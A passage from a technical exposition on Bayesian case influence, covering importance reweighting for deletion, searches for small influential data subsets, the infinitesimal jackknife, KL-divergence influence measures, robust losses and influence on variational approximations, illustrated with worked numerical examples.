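One could also differentiate the sampling algorithm itself. Nguyen and colleagues note that this might give less noisy estimates, but it requires a new run for every quantity of interest. They did not compare the two approaches.

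### Deleting a datum by reweighting the draws

The same table can also give an estimate of full deletion that involves no straight-line extrapolation. The posterior without datum i is proportional to the full posterior divided by p(z_i|θ). Dividing by that probability is the same as multiplying by exp(ℓ_i(θ)), so

E_without i[φ] = E[φ exp(ℓ_i)] / E[exp(ℓ_i)]

where both averages on the right are over the full posterior. An analyst gives each draw the weight exp(ℓ_i(θ_s)) and takes the weighted average of φ. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It favours draws that fit the datum badly, since those become more plausible once the datum is gone. If we replace exp(ℓ_i − E[ℓ_i]) with 1 + ℓ_i − E[ℓ_i], the ratio turns into the first-order prediction, so the covariance method is a linearised version of reweighting.

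The exponential makes the weights erratic. In a Gaussian model with posterior precision P, a datum i that contributes precision c has leverage v = c/P. For θ far from the centre, the squared weight grows like exp(cθ²) and the posterior density falls like exp(−Pθ²/2). Their product has a finite integral only if c < P/2. The weights therefore have infinite variance when v ≥ 1/2, and a few extreme draws dominate the average however large S is.

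A finite variance doesn't guarantee a usable estimate either. All four measurements in the example have a leverage of 0.2, but reweighting works far better for some than for others. The last column of this table gives the number of independent draws from the new posterior equivalent to 1,000 reweighted draws, calculated with the usual formula based on the variance of the weights.

| Datum | Relative standard error of the estimated derivative of the mean | Worth of 1,000 draws after reweighting |
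|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 251 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 742 |
| 3 | 12% | 952 |
| 8 | 4.5% | less than 1 |

Deleting the datum 8 moves the posterior mean from 2.8 to 1.5, a shift of 2.9 original standard deviations. Reweighting would be exact with infinitely many draws, but it is unreliable with 1,000 because only about two of them fall below 1.5, where half of the new posterior lies. The covariance method has little noise here, but its extrapolation gives only 80% of the change.

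Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017) offer a partial remedy, Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which they developed for leave-one-out cross-validation. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest fifth of the weights and replace those weights with the values expected under the fitted distribution. This stops a single draw from dominating. The fitted shape parameter, k, also serves as a diagnostic. The weights have finite variance if k is below 0.5. In practice the estimates remain usable up to about 0.7, above which Vehtari et al. recommend refitting without the datum.

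In the Gaussian model, the far tail of the weights has k equal to the leverage, so k should be 0.2 for all four data. But 1,000 draws don't reach the far tail. For the datum 8, the part they do reach resembles a tail with k near or above 1, so the diagnostic would correctly indicate a refit. Refitting is needed because smoothing cannot supply draws in a region that the sampler hardly visited.

Reweighting becomes less reliable when several data points are removed at once, because their weights multiply. Covariances add, so they are much easier to use when searching for influential groups.

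### Finding a few data that reverse a conclusion

Nguyen and colleagues ask whether removing a small fraction of the data, at most 1%, could overturn a conclusion. They have in mind someone who wants to apply a finding elsewhere. For example, if the result of a trial in Mexico depends on a handful of households, a policymaker in another country has reason to doubt that it will carry over.

Rerunning MCMC for every subset is infeasible. There are more than 10^54 ways to remove 0.1% of 16,560 households, so at a minute per run the search would take about 10^48 years. In the first-order approximation, the effects of removing individual data points add up, so the worst group consists of the points with the largest estimated effects in the unwanted direction. We can find it by sorting the N estimated effects.

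The analyst can then refit once without the proposed group. If the conclusion changes, it is fragile, even if the approximation that found the group was poor. If it doesn't change, removing some other group might still change it.

The method did well on the Mexican data, which come from a randomised trial of microcredit. The model is a linear regression of household profit on access to credit. With all the data, the estimated effect on profit is −4.55 with a posterior standard deviation of 5.79, so the 95% interval runs from about −16 to 7. The method predicted that removing 16 households (0.1%) would make the posterior mean positive, and that removing a different 0.36% would make the whole interval negative. Refitting confirmed both predictions. Even when Nguyen and colleagues removed 5% of the data, the straight-line prediction stayed close to the refitted values.

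They also tried two hierarchical models, in which each country or region has its own parameters, called random effects, drawn from a common distribution. One model covers 3,493 households with negative profits from seven microcredit trials. The other relates drought to tree deaths across Europe over 30 years. In the tree study, more available water is associated with fewer deaths, with a coefficient of −1.88 and an interval from −2.81 to −0.94. For each change, the table gives the smallest fraction of the data, among those tried, whose removal the method predicted would be enough.

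| Study | Change in the conclusion | Predicted removal | Result of refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit, linear regression | Sign of the mean | 0.10% | Confirmed |
| Microcredit, linear regression | Interval excludes zero | 0.36% | Confirmed |
| Microcredit, hierarchical | Interval excludes zero | 0.60% | Not confirmed |
| Tree deaths | Interval includes zero | 0.10% | Confirmed |
| Tree deaths | Sign of the mean | 0.17% | Needed 0.22% |
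| Tree deaths | Interval excludes zero on the other side | 0.17% | Needed 1.0% |

In the tree study, fewer than 200 of the 87,390 observations determine the sign of the effect, which is rather alarming for the ecological conclusion. The method found these observations but mispredicted how far removing them would move the results, particularly the interval endpoints. In both hierarchical models, it generally predicted a larger change than the refits produced. In the smaller model, enlarging the group proposed for removal sometimes moved the interval the wrong way, so some observations in the group must have had effects opposite to their estimates.

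Part of the trouble is noise in the influence estimates. Sorting is more likely to put a datum in the proposed group if its error happens to point in the chosen direction, so the group's total tends to be exaggerated. To measure this effect, Nguyen and colleagues ran 960 chains on a random subsample of 2,000 tree observations and averaged the estimates across chains to get nearly noise-free influences. For a group fixed in advance, the nominal 95% intervals contained the noise-free total at least 91% of the time. For groups chosen by sorting, when the question was whether the interval excludes zero, they contained it less than 15% of the time in the worst case.

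In the hierarchical microcredit model, the intervals were too narrow even for fixed groups, and their coverage was up to 15% below the nominal level. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that blocks of 10 draws were too short for this model.

The other part is curvature. In the hierarchical microcredit model, linear predictions for the interval endpoints were accurate until about 1.8% of the data had been removed, and badly wrong beyond that. In the tree subsample, they began to fail at about 1.1% removed.

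The structure of the models probably explains most of the contrast. The linear regression has three parameters, each informed by thousands of households, so a single household has almost no leverage. The tree model has two random effects for each of 2,913 regions and two for each of 30 years, nearly 6,000 in all, and only 30 observations inform each region's effects. The loss on an observation varies mostly with its region's effects, so it correlates only weakly with the Europe-wide coefficient, which makes the influence estimate noisy. The observation also has high leverage on its region's effects, which makes the response to deletion nonlinear.

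### The infinitesimal jackknife

Giordano and Broderick check the same derivatives collectively, by using them to estimate how much a posterior average would vary across new datasets. Their estimate, which they call the infinitesimal jackknife, is the sum of the squared deviations of the influences I_i from their mean.

The posterior variance instead measures how uncertain φ is, given these data and assuming that the model is right. The two agree as the dataset grows if the model is correct and has a fixed number of parameters, but if the model is wrong they can differ however large the dataset gets.

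The bootstrap is the standard way to estimate how much an estimate varies between datasets. It repeatedly draws N data points at random with replacement from the original N and refits the model. Each resample gives datum i a whole-number weight w_i, the number of times it was drawn. The infinitesimal jackknife replaces each refit with the first-order prediction Σ_i (w_i − 1) I_i and takes the variance over resamples. Comparing it with the bootstrap therefore tests the derivatives I_i against hundreds of actual refits.

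Comparison with the bootstrap is an easier test than deletion in one respect, because every resample contains N data and so the total weight never changes. In the four-number example, the posterior precision is 5 in each resample, and the infinitesimal jackknife and the full bootstrap give exactly the same variance, 1.16. Yet the same derivatives underestimate the effect of deletion by 20%. Agreement on a total is also weak evidence that each individual influence is accurate.

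Giordano and Broderick prove that the estimate converges to the right variance even if the model is wrong. Their proof assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed, the log-likelihood is smooth, and a single parameter value fits best, with the negative log-likelihood curving upward in every direction at that value.

The proof breaks down for models in which the number of random effects grows with the data. For example, when animals are counted at many sites, each with its own abundance, visiting more sites gives a more precise overall average but leaves each site's abundance as uncertain as before. The losses for two counts from the same site therefore keep fluctuating together, and the second-derivative terms for such pairs are about N times larger than in a model of fixed size. For a class of these models, Giordano and Broderick prove that the second-order error does not vanish when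 evaluated at the true data distribution. They conjecture that the estimate is therefore inconsistent, meaning it would stay wrong even with unlimited data. The error shrinks as the random effects become better determined.

Their simulations of the animal counts are consistent with this. With one count per site on average, the infinitesimal jackknife underestimated the true variance, and more data didn't help. With ten counts per site, a small bias remained, but the estimate was about as good as the bootstrap's.

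They also ran 56 regression models from a textbook on 14 real datasets, producing 768 variances and covariances to compare. Sampling and the infinitesimal jackknife took 58 minutes in total, and the bootstrap took about 267 hours. On datasets larger than the median of 240 observations, Monte Carlo noise could account for most of the disagreement between the two methods. On smaller datasets the infinitesimal jackknife was no closer to the bootstrap than the ordinary posterior covariance was.

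The election forecast is a harder case. Its model combines 361 national polls from 2016 with random effects for 44 polling firms and state vote shares that drift over time. One MCMC run took 27 hours, and 100 bootstrap refits took 1,231 hours. The infinitesimal jackknife and the bootstrap differed by more than Monte Carlo noise could explain, but both put the variance from resampling polls at less than a tenth of the posterior variance. Most of the forecast's uncertainty therefore came from sources that more polls of the same kind would hardly reduce, and an analyst would have reached that conclusion from the first run alone.

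### Data that come in clusters

When observations come in clusters, such as pupils in schools, researchers often want to know how the results would change with different schools. Luo and Ji (2026), in *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, evaluate a version that treats each cluster as one datum. A cluster's loss is the sum of the losses on its observations plus the negative log density of its random effect.

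The extra density term causes a problem when predicting the deletion of a cluster. Setting the cluster's weight to zero removes the prior on its random effect along with its data, which leaves that effect with a flat distribution that cannot be normalised. Weighting only the losses on the cluster's observations is better, because at weight zero the unused random effect then integrates out without affecting the rest of the posterior.

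Luo and Ji ran four simulation studies with quantities common in psychology, and deliberately fitted Gaussian models to data with heavy tails and uneven noise. In a model of an indirect effect (the part of one variable's effect on another that passes through a third) with 1,000 observations, the true standard error was 0.201. The posterior standard deviation averaged 0.034, which is 83% too low. The infinitesimal jackknife gave 0.098 and the bootstrap 0.097, both about half the true value, because rare extreme observations inflate the true variability and most samples contain few of them. But intervals based on the infinitesimal jackknife had 94% coverage, compared with 58% for those based on the posterior standard deviation. When the Gaussian model was correct, all three methods came within 4% of the true standard error.

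The results for clustered data were weaker. For the share of variance that lies between clusters, every method underestimated the standard error by about a third when there were only 40 clusters of five, and intervals from the infinitesimal jackknife had only 73% coverage. With 120 clusters, the infinitesimal jackknife's error fell to 19%, compared with 34% for the posterior standard deviation. All the models were small and had efficient samplers, and Luo and Ji did not test the method on real data.

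### Many data, few directions

The influences of different data are far from independent. Iba studies the matrix W whose entries are the posterior covariances between losses,

W_ij = Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

and regards it as a kernel, a measure of similarity between data. Two data are similar if the same changes in the parameters raise or lower both losses. For a large dataset and a model of fixed size with a weak prior, W_ij is approximately ∇ℓ_iᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_j. This approximation has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the model has parameters, however many data there are.

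Iba fits a two-parameter model to the estimated lifespans of 59 women from ancient Egypt, and W has two sizeable eigenvalues and 57 negligible ones. The eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue is concentrated on the women who lived longest, so the fit is most sensitive to their records. Iba also fits a smoothing model with 20 parameters in its likelihood to 280 yearly counts of Prussian soldiers killed by horse kicks. Here W has 20 clearly non-zero eigenvalues, and the first five to ten would be enough for a rough approximation.

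We can therefore replace the N losses with a few weighted sums of them, one for each leading eigenvector. Iba shows that the resulting error in any influence is at most the posterior standard deviation of φ times the square root of the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

This saves no computation for first derivatives, since finding the eigenvectors usually takes more work than computing the N covariances. It helps with second derivatives, which could correct for some of the curvature that made the predictions for hierarchical models inaccurate. There is a second derivative for every pair of data, so a full table takes about N² × S operations. The effect of deleting a single group can be computed without the table by adding up the group's losses within each draw and then computing one third-order cumulant of φ with that total, which takes no more computation than the first-order method. But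 a bootstrap requires a new total for every resample, so it is faster to compute the cumulants once for the few leading directions and reuse them.

Building W still takes about N² × S operations. Iba reduces this number by using only some of the draws to find the leading directions, and then all of them to compute the cumulants. The full N × N matrix must fit in memory, so the method won't work for very large datasets unless the directions can be found without storing the matrix. Iba has tested the second-order approach on a single example, and nobody has yet reported whether it corrects the predictions for models like the one in the tree study.

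## Measuring the change in the whole posterior

The covariance formula requires a quantity of interest φ, but sometimes nobody has chosen one. Several people may plan to use the posterior for different purposes, or an analyst may only want a list of records to double-check. In such cases, it helps to have one number per datum that measures how far the whole distribution would move.

### The derivative of the log density

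Dividing the derivative of the posterior density by the density itself gives

∂ log p_w(θ)/∂w_i = E_w[ℓ_i] − ℓ_i(θ)

Multiplying this function by φ(θ) and averaging over the posterior gives the covariance formula again, so it determines the response of every posterior average.

Write p for the full posterior and p₋ᵢ for the posterior without datum i. Deletion multiplies the unnormalised density by exp(ℓ_i(θ)), so

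log p₋ᵢ(θ) = log p(θ) + ℓ_i(θ) − log E[exp(ℓ_i)]

where the average is over the full posterior. Extrapolating the log density in a straight line to weight zero gives the same expression with E[ℓ_i] in place of the last term. The extrapolation therefore gets the shape of the new log density exactly right and is wrong only by a constant. Take the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 8 again, and look at θ = 1.5, the posterior mean once the 8 is gone. The extrapolation predicts that deleting the 8 will raise the log density there by 7.505, and the true rise is 4.113. The gap is 3.392, and it is 3.392 at every other θ too.

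### KL divergence as a measure of case influence

That constant is the KL divergence from the full posterior to the deleted one. Averaging log p − log p₋ᵢ over the full posterior gives

KL(p‖p₋ᵢ) = log E[exp(ℓ_i)] − E[ℓ_i]

In the 1980s, statisticians began using divergences like this one to measure the influence of single cases. Guttman and Peña (1992) recount in *A Bayesian Look at Diagnostics in the Univariate Linear Model* that Johnson and Geisser (1983) compared predictive or posterior distributions with and without a case in linear models. McCulloch (1989) let the weight of a case vary continuously, adapting Cook's local method by replacing a change in likelihood with the KL divergence. Carlin and Polson (1991) justified the divergence as a utility function and showed how to compute it with Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC.

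The exact formula contains an average of exponentials, which is hard to estimate from draws. Expanding it in powers of ℓ_i − E[ℓ_i] gives something easier:

KL(p‖p₋ᵢ) = ½ Var(ℓ_i) + ⅙ E[(ℓ_i − E[ℓ_i])³] + …

For a smaller change in weight, the leading term of the divergence is ½(w_i − 1)² Var(ℓ_i). The first-order term vanishes because the divergence is zero at full weight and cannot be negative. An analyst who already has the table of losses can compute this variance for each column.

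| Datum | ½ Var(ℓ_i) | Exact KL, full to deleted | Exact KL, deleted to full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.334 | 0.417 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 2.714 | 3.392 | 4.238 |

The approximation ranks the four data correctly but is too low for all of them. For the datum 8, adding the third-order term raises the approximation from 2.71 to 3.26. The two directions of the divergence share a second-order term and differ from the third order on.

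Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, gives closed forms for linear regression with known noise variance σ². If datum i has residual r and leverage v, the variance of its loss is r²v/σ² + v²/2, and twice the exact divergence is r²v/(σ²(1 − v)) − v − log(1 − v). Plummer defines the deletion measure as the divergence itself, but the printed formula gives twice that. As the leverage approaches 1, the exact divergence goes to infinity while the variance stays finite, so the approximation fails for the same high-leverage data as first-order deletion does.

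The KL divergence also depends on changes in uncertainty. Guttman and Peña add the divergences in both directions and find that, for regression coefficients, part of the total comes from Cook's distance, which measures how far the fitted coefficients move relative to their uncertainty, and the rest comes from changes in the spread of the posterior. For the datum 8, the shift in the mean accounts for 7.605 of the total of 7.630. For the datum 3, which hardly moves the mean, about 70% of the total comes from the loss of precision.

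### Curvature and the choice of path

Millar and Stewart (2007), in *Assessment of locally influential observations in Bayesian models*, showed that the variance of the loss is also the curvature of the KL divergence as a function of w_i, evaluated at full weight. For counts with a Poisson or binomial likelihood, they interpreted this curvature as sensitivity to a slight error in the assumed dispersion, much as Cook interpreted a reduced weight in regression.

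The same curvature appears if we replace KL by another smooth divergence. van der Linde (2007), in *Local Influence on Posterior Distributions under Multiplicative Modes of Perturbation*, explains this through the Fisher information, which is the variance of the derivative of a log density with respect to a parameter. Here the parameter is the weight and the derivative is E[ℓ_i] − ℓ_i(θ), so the Fisher information is Var(ℓ_i). Each divergence is approximately this variance times its own constant when the weight changes only slightly. Deletion is a big change, though, and the divergences then behave very differently. These are the values for deleting the datum 8:

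| Divergence | Second-order approximation | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| KL, full to deleted | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| KL, deleted to full | 2.71 | 4.24 |
| Chi-squared | 5.43 | about 81,000 |

The chi-squared divergence is the posterior average of (p₋ᵢ/p − 1)², so it is dominated by places where the deleted posterior is much denser than the full one. In this example, the places that contribute most lie almost eight standard deviations below the full posterior mean, where a sampler will almost never draw a point. The squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so it grows slowly once the two posteriors are well apart. *Bayes Sensitivity with Fisher-Rao Metric* (2014) uses a related measure, the angle between the square roots of the two densities. For the datum 8, this angle is 1.17, and its maximum is π/2, or about 1.57.

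Curvature also depends on the route from the full posterior to the deleted one. We can lower the datum's weight, or we can mix the two posteriors in proportions 1 − λ and λ and raise λ from 0 to 1. Van der Linde shows that the curvature of KL along the mixture route equals the chi-squared divergence exactly. For the datum 8, the curvature is 5.4 when we lower the weight and 81,000 when we mix, although both routes end at the same distribution. Van der Linde suggests that the mixture may be preferable because its total probability is always finite, which is not guaranteed for a weighted posterior. In this example, however, lowering the weight is clearly better for predicting the effect of deletion.

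Thomas, MacEachern and Peruggia (2018), in *Reconciling Curvature and Importance Sampling Based Procedures for Summarizing Case Influence*, connect curvature with the importance weights exp(ℓ_i). The logarithms of these weights are the losses, so the covariance matrix of the log weights is also the matrix of curvatures. An analyst can summarise influence from this matrix without averaging exponentials. *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators* (2008) proposes another summary, the number of finite moments of the weights. When the noise variance is known, this number depends only on leverage, so it would not separate the 8 from the 3.

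### Groups, leverage and outliers

If several weights change at once by amounts δ_i, the divergence is approximately

½ Σ_i Σ_j δ_i δ_j Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

This is the matrix W that Iba studied. Its leading eigenvector gives the combination of weight changes, of a given total size, that moves the posterior furthest. The off-diagonal terms matter when similar data shift the posterior in the same direction. If a dataset contains an outlier twice, deleting both copies produces, to second order, four times the KL divergence of deleting one. A search that tries one datum at a time can easily miss such a pair.

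A datum can be influential because of its inputs or its outcome. Plummer separates the two by defining a leverage for any Bayesian model. The leverage is the average KL divergence between the predictions for a new outcome at the datum's inputs under two parameter values drawn independently from the posterior. In linear regression, it equals the usual leverage. Dividing the datum's share of the total variance by its share of the total leverage gives an outlier score, where 1 is average. In the four-number example, all the leverages are equal and the 8 contributes 87% of the variance, so its score is 3.5.

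Plummer tried this on measurements of 2,835 abalone, using a model that predicts the weight of an abalone's meat from its size and sex. One animal accounted for nearly half the total influence. Its recorded height was 226 and its length 91, which is most likely a data error. Another animal, which had the least meat for its weight in the dataset, had the highest outlier score but little influence or leverage.

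A second dataset recorded hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, in 2011. The most outlying hour was from midnight to 1 am on 2 May, when crowds gathered in the city after the announcement of Osama bin Laden's death. Grouping the hours into days picked out public holidays and the day Hurricane Irene arrived. In these cases the scores led to explanations that the model could not represent, which is a good reason to look at a datum before deciding whether to drop it.

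The widely applicable information criterion, a common score for comparing models, also uses these variances. It adds a penalty for fitting and testing a model on the same data, equal to the sum of Var(ℓ_i) over all data. In the four-number example, the model has one parameter and the penalty is 6.3, of which 5.4 comes from the datum 8.

### Moving one datum to infinity

Robust statisticians ask whether the effect of a hypothetical datum, placed at a point z by a recording error, would stay within some limit however extreme z was.

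The posterior influence function makes this precise. Replace a fraction ε of the data distribution by a point mass at z, and differentiate the posterior density with respect to ε at zero. In terms of datum weights, this lowers every existing weight to 1 − ε and adds a new datum at z with weight Nε. With ℓ_z for the loss on the new datum, the derivative for an ordinary posterior is

p(θ) · { N (E[ℓ_z] − ℓ_z(θ)) − Σ_i (E[ℓ_i] − ℓ_i(θ)) }

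Only the first term in the braces depends on z. If the whole expression stays below a single bound for all z and θ, statisticians call the posterior globally bias-robust.

A Gaussian likelihood fails this test. In the four-number example, let θ be one standard deviation above the posterior mean. Then E[ℓ_z] − ℓ_z(θ) is 0.447(z − 2.8), which is 2.3 for a reading of 8, 35 for a reading of 80 and 357 for a reading of 800. This happens because the Gaussian loss uses squared error, so the further a reading is above the posterior mean, the more a small increase in θ reduces its loss.

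One remedy is to choose a likelihood with heavier tails. With a Cauchy likelihood the loss is log(1 + (z − θ)²) plus a constant, and the difference between its values at any two fixed θ shrinks to zero as z grows. Another remedy keeps the Gaussian model and changes the loss. The density power divergence leads to the loss

−((1 + γ)/γ) · p(z|θ)^γ + ∫ p(x|θ)^(1+γ) dx

for some γ > 0. The logarithm of a density goes to minus infinity as the density goes to zero, but a positive power of it only goes to zero, so a very improbable datum has almost no say about θ. As γ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary loss again, up to a constant. For a Gaussian with variance 1 and γ = 0.5, the table shows how strongly one reading favours θ = 3 over θ = 2, measured by the difference in loss.

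| Reading | Ordinary loss | Density power loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 77.5 | effectively 0 |

Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, prove boundedness for a wider family of losses, based on the Hölder divergence, that includes this one. Their model scales the density p(z|θ) by a factor α between 0 and 1, the share of clean data, and the posterior covers θ and α together. Adding contamination at z changes the loss at a rate equal to a bounded factor times

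p(z|θ)^γ − (the average of p(z_i|θ)^γ over the data)

If the model's density never exceeds M, both terms lie between 0 and M^γ, so the absolute value of their difference is at most M^γ. Subtracting the posterior average at most doubles this bound. Multiplying by the posterior density, which they assume is bounded, then gives a bound that holds for all z, θ and α.

The effect of a very distant datum is therefore bounded but not zero. With the density power loss, such a datum makes smaller values of α more probable, so it counts as evidence that some of the data are bad. The assumption about M excludes some common models, such as a Gaussian whose noise level can be arbitrarily close to zero. The density of that model has no maximum, so the proof needs a lower limit on the noise.

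A bounded derivative describes only a tiny amount of contamination, so it gives no guarantee for a dataset in which a fifth of the records are wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues prove a separate bound for a fixed share of contamination. Under a condition on the curvature of the loss, the squared error in the best-fitting parameters is at most a constant times that share times the average of p(z|θ)^γ over the outliers. This average is small only if the outliers are far from the good data. In the table, a reading of 4 is close enough to have half its ordinary effect.

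The choice of which derivative to bound also matters. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, study neural networks that map a summary of a dataset directly to a posterior. Their method adjusts the summary to reduce the effect of outliers, and they prove that the first derivative of the KL divergence with respect to ε is bounded over all z. But this divergence has its minimum at ε = 0, so the first derivative there is zero whenever the posterior changes smoothly, even for the fragile Gaussian posterior. The second derivative would distinguish fragile posteriors from robust ones, since for the Gaussian it grows with the square of z. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the density at each point would be a stronger result. Their experiments are better evidence for the method, showing large gains over the unadjusted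 network in most settings and some deterioration when contamination is severe.

### When the divergence is large but the conclusion is the same

Most analysts eventually report a mean, an interval or a decision, and they can't tell from a KL divergence whether any of these would change. Nguyen and colleagues make this objection to the whole literature on case influence. They know of no systematic way to work out from the divergence how sensitive a decision is, and they cite Huggins and colleagues (2020), who showed that KL can mislead someone comparing means or variances.

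Suppose deleting a datum shifts each of 1,000 independent Gaussian parameters by a tenth of its posterior standard deviation. The divergence is 5, more than for the datum 8, even though no parameter has moved noticeably. The divergence can also be small when the mean moves far. If deletion moves 1% of the probability to a place 1,000 standard deviations away, the divergence from the full to the deleted posterior is only 0.01, but the mean shifts by ten standard deviations.

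The covariance of φ and ℓ_i is at most the product of their standard deviations, so the first-order effect of deletion on any posterior average is at most sd(ℓ_i) posterior standard deviations of φ. A low variance of ℓ_i therefore rules out a large first-order effect on any φ, while a high variance shows only that some quantity is sensitive. The limit is 0.17 for the datum 3 and 2.33 for the datum 8, where the effect on the posterior mean nearly reaches it. Pinsker's inequality bounds the exact change in any posterior probability after deletion by the square root of half the divergence. This bound is 0.09 for the datum 3, but for the datum 8 it is above 1 and so uninformative, since no probability can change by more than 1.

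One can also measure the divergence for only part of the posterior. Van der Linde did this with 21 observations from a chemical plant. Observation 21 had the most influence on every part. Of the next four, two mainly affected the regression coefficients, one the noise level and one the prediction of a future outcome. A single score for the full posterior would not have shown these differences. Millar and Stewart give a version for predictions, which replaces ℓ_i by its average given a future outcome and takes the variance over future outcomes. This variance never exceeds Var(ℓ_i). In the four-number example, deleting the 8 gives a KL divergence of 0.68 for the distribution of the next measurement and 3.39 for the distribution of θ. The first is smaller because most of the uncertainty about the next measurement is noise that no datum can remove.

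If a particular conclusion matters, the covariance with the relevant φ is the better measure. The divergence is more useful for choosing which records to inspect, and when the posterior will serve as the prior in another analysis. It also suits cases where someone has promised to delete a person's data, because an outsider looking for traces of the record could examine any feature of the posterior.

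## Influence on variational parameters and on the position of posterior samples

A KL divergence measures how far deleting a datum would move the posterior, but someone who has promised to delete a record needs the new posterior. Reweighting draws from the old posterior can provide it, unless hardly any of those draws fall where the new posterior lies, as happens when the datum 8 is removed from the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 8. Another approach is to describe the posterior with a limited set of adjustable numbers, called variational parameters, and estimate how they change with a datum's weight.

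### Learning as the minimisation of an energy

Fu and colleagues treat Bayesian learning as an optimisation problem. They choose a family of distributions over θ, indexed by a vector γ, and an energy that measures how badly each member fits. With datum weights, the energy is

F_w(γ) = w_1 h_1(γ) + … + w_N h_N(γ) + f(γ)

where h_i depends on datum i alone and f contains everything else, including the prior. Learning finds the γ̂ that minimises the energy. This sum has the same form as the weighted total loss, with γ in place of θ, so the derivation of the classical influence function carries over unchanged:

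∂γ̂/∂w_i = −(∇²F)⁻¹ ∇h_i(γ̂)

To delete the datum, one subtracts this vector from γ̂.

The choice of family limits which changes the method can represent. If the family contains only single points, the energy is the total loss and the result is the classical influence function. If it contains every distribution over θ, the energy is the average of L_w plus the average log density. The weighted posterior minimises this energy, and differentiating that posterior gives the covariance formula again. Fu and colleagues use two families between these extremes. One contains simple approximations such as Gaussians, and the other contains shifted copies of an already sampled posterior.

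### The mean and variance of a Gaussian approximation

In variational inference, the energy is the negative evidence lower bound. Writing E_q for an average under the approximation q, it is

F_w(q) = w_1 E_q[ℓ_1] + … + w_N E_q[ℓ_N] + KL(q‖prior)

so h_i is the average loss on datum i. The minimiser of this energy is the member of the family closest to the weighted posterior.

Suppose there is one parameter and q is Gaussian with mean m and variance V. For any smooth function g, the derivative of E_q[g] is E_q[g′] with respect to m and ½E_q[g″] with respect to V. The spread of q also contributes −½ log V to the energy. Setting both derivatives of the energy to zero gives

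E_q[L′] = 0 and 1/V = E_q[L″]

The fitted precision is therefore the curvature of the total loss averaged over q, not the curvature at a single point. Differentiating again gives the entries of ∇²F:

- 1/V for the mean with itself
- ½E_q[L‴] for the mean with the variance
- ¼E_q[L⁗] + 1/(2V²) for the variance with itself

The gradient of h_i has the entries E_q[ℓ_i′] and ½E_q[ℓ_i″]. If the total loss is quadratic, its third and fourth derivatives are zero, and the influence on the two parameters is

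∂m/∂w_i = −V E_q[ℓ_i′] and ∂V/∂w_i = −V² E_q[ℓ_i″]

For the datum 8, V is 0.2, the average slope of the loss is −5.2 and its curvature is 1. The formulas give an influence of 1.04 on the mean and −0.04 on the variance, the same values that the covariance formula gives.

A model of counts illustrates the effect of the higher derivatives. Suppose the counts 2, 3, 3 and 12 come from a Poisson distribution with an unknown rate, θ is the logarithm of the rate, and the prior on θ is flat. The loss on a count y is e^θ − yθ plus a constant. The Gaussian average of e^θ has a closed form, and so does the Gaussian fit. Its variance V is one over the total count, or 0.05, and its mean m is log 5 − 0.025 = 1.584. The exact posterior has mean 1.584 and variance 0.051, so the approximation is good.

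The influence of the count 12 on this fit is 0.365 for the mean and −0.030 for the variance, and the exact values are 0.365 and −0.032. Leaving out the third and fourth derivatives would give 0.350 and −0.0125, which is close for the mean but much too small in magnitude for the variance. Poisson counts are more informative about the log rate when the rate is higher. Giving the 12 more weight raises the estimated rate, so all four counts become more informative. The cross term ½E_q[L‴] accounts for this.

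The influence on the spread is the same whether we describe it by the variance, the standard deviation or the precision, but extrapolating each one to deletion gives a different answer. For the datum 8, extrapolating the variance predicts a variance of 0.24 after deletion. Extrapolating the standard deviation, as Fu and colleagues do, predicts 0.242. Extrapolating the precision takes it from 5 to 4, which gives the exact variance of 0.25.

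### Accurate influence from an inaccurate approximation

Variational approximations often misstate the posterior's spread and correlations, which might make their influence estimates equally poor. Suppose two parameters have a Gaussian posterior with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The closest pair of independent Gaussians has the correct means but variances of only 0.36. Suppose also that a datum measures θ_2 alone, with noise variance 1, and its reading is one unit above the posterior mean of θ_2. Because the parameters are correlated, increasing this datum's weight raises the posterior mean of θ_1 at a rate of 0.8 per unit of weight.

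Applying the covariance formula to draws from the approximation gives an influence of zero, because θ_1 and θ_2 are independent under the approximation. Differentiating the fit gives exactly 0.8. The energy still contains the original losses, so its Hessian with respect to the two means is the true precision matrix, whose inverse is the true covariance matrix.

The general formula, which Giordano, Broderick and Jordan prove in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, is

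∂E_q[φ]/∂w_i = −∇E_q[φ]ᵀ (∇²F)⁻¹ ∇E_q[ℓ_i]

with gradients taken with respect to the parameters of q. They mainly use it in the other direction. Replacing ℓ_i with a second quantity of interest and dropping the minus sign turns the right-hand side into an estimate of the posterior covariance of the two quantities. Physicists call this linear response. In the example, it recovers the variances of 1 and the correlation of 0.8 from a fit that has neither. If this estimate disagrees with the covariance under q itself, the approximation must be getting some variances or covariances wrong.

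In Giordano, Broderick and Jordan's experiments, linear response matched the covariances from MCMC closely and took less than a tenth of the time. A Gaussian fitted at the posterior's peak matched them less well. Linear response works if the approximate average of φ stays close to the exact one as the weights change. Giordano et al. know of no practical way to check this except to compare the results with those of a slower, more accurate method. The condition holds for the means of any Gaussian posterior but fails for the variances. In the example, the true variance of θ_1 falls at a rate of 0.64 as the datum's weight rises, but the variance in the independent approximation does not change.

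### Dividing a datum out of an approximation

Exact deletion divides the posterior by p(z_i|θ) and rescales the result. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, imitate this division within a chosen family. They look for the q that minimises

KL(q‖posterior) − E_q[ℓ_i]

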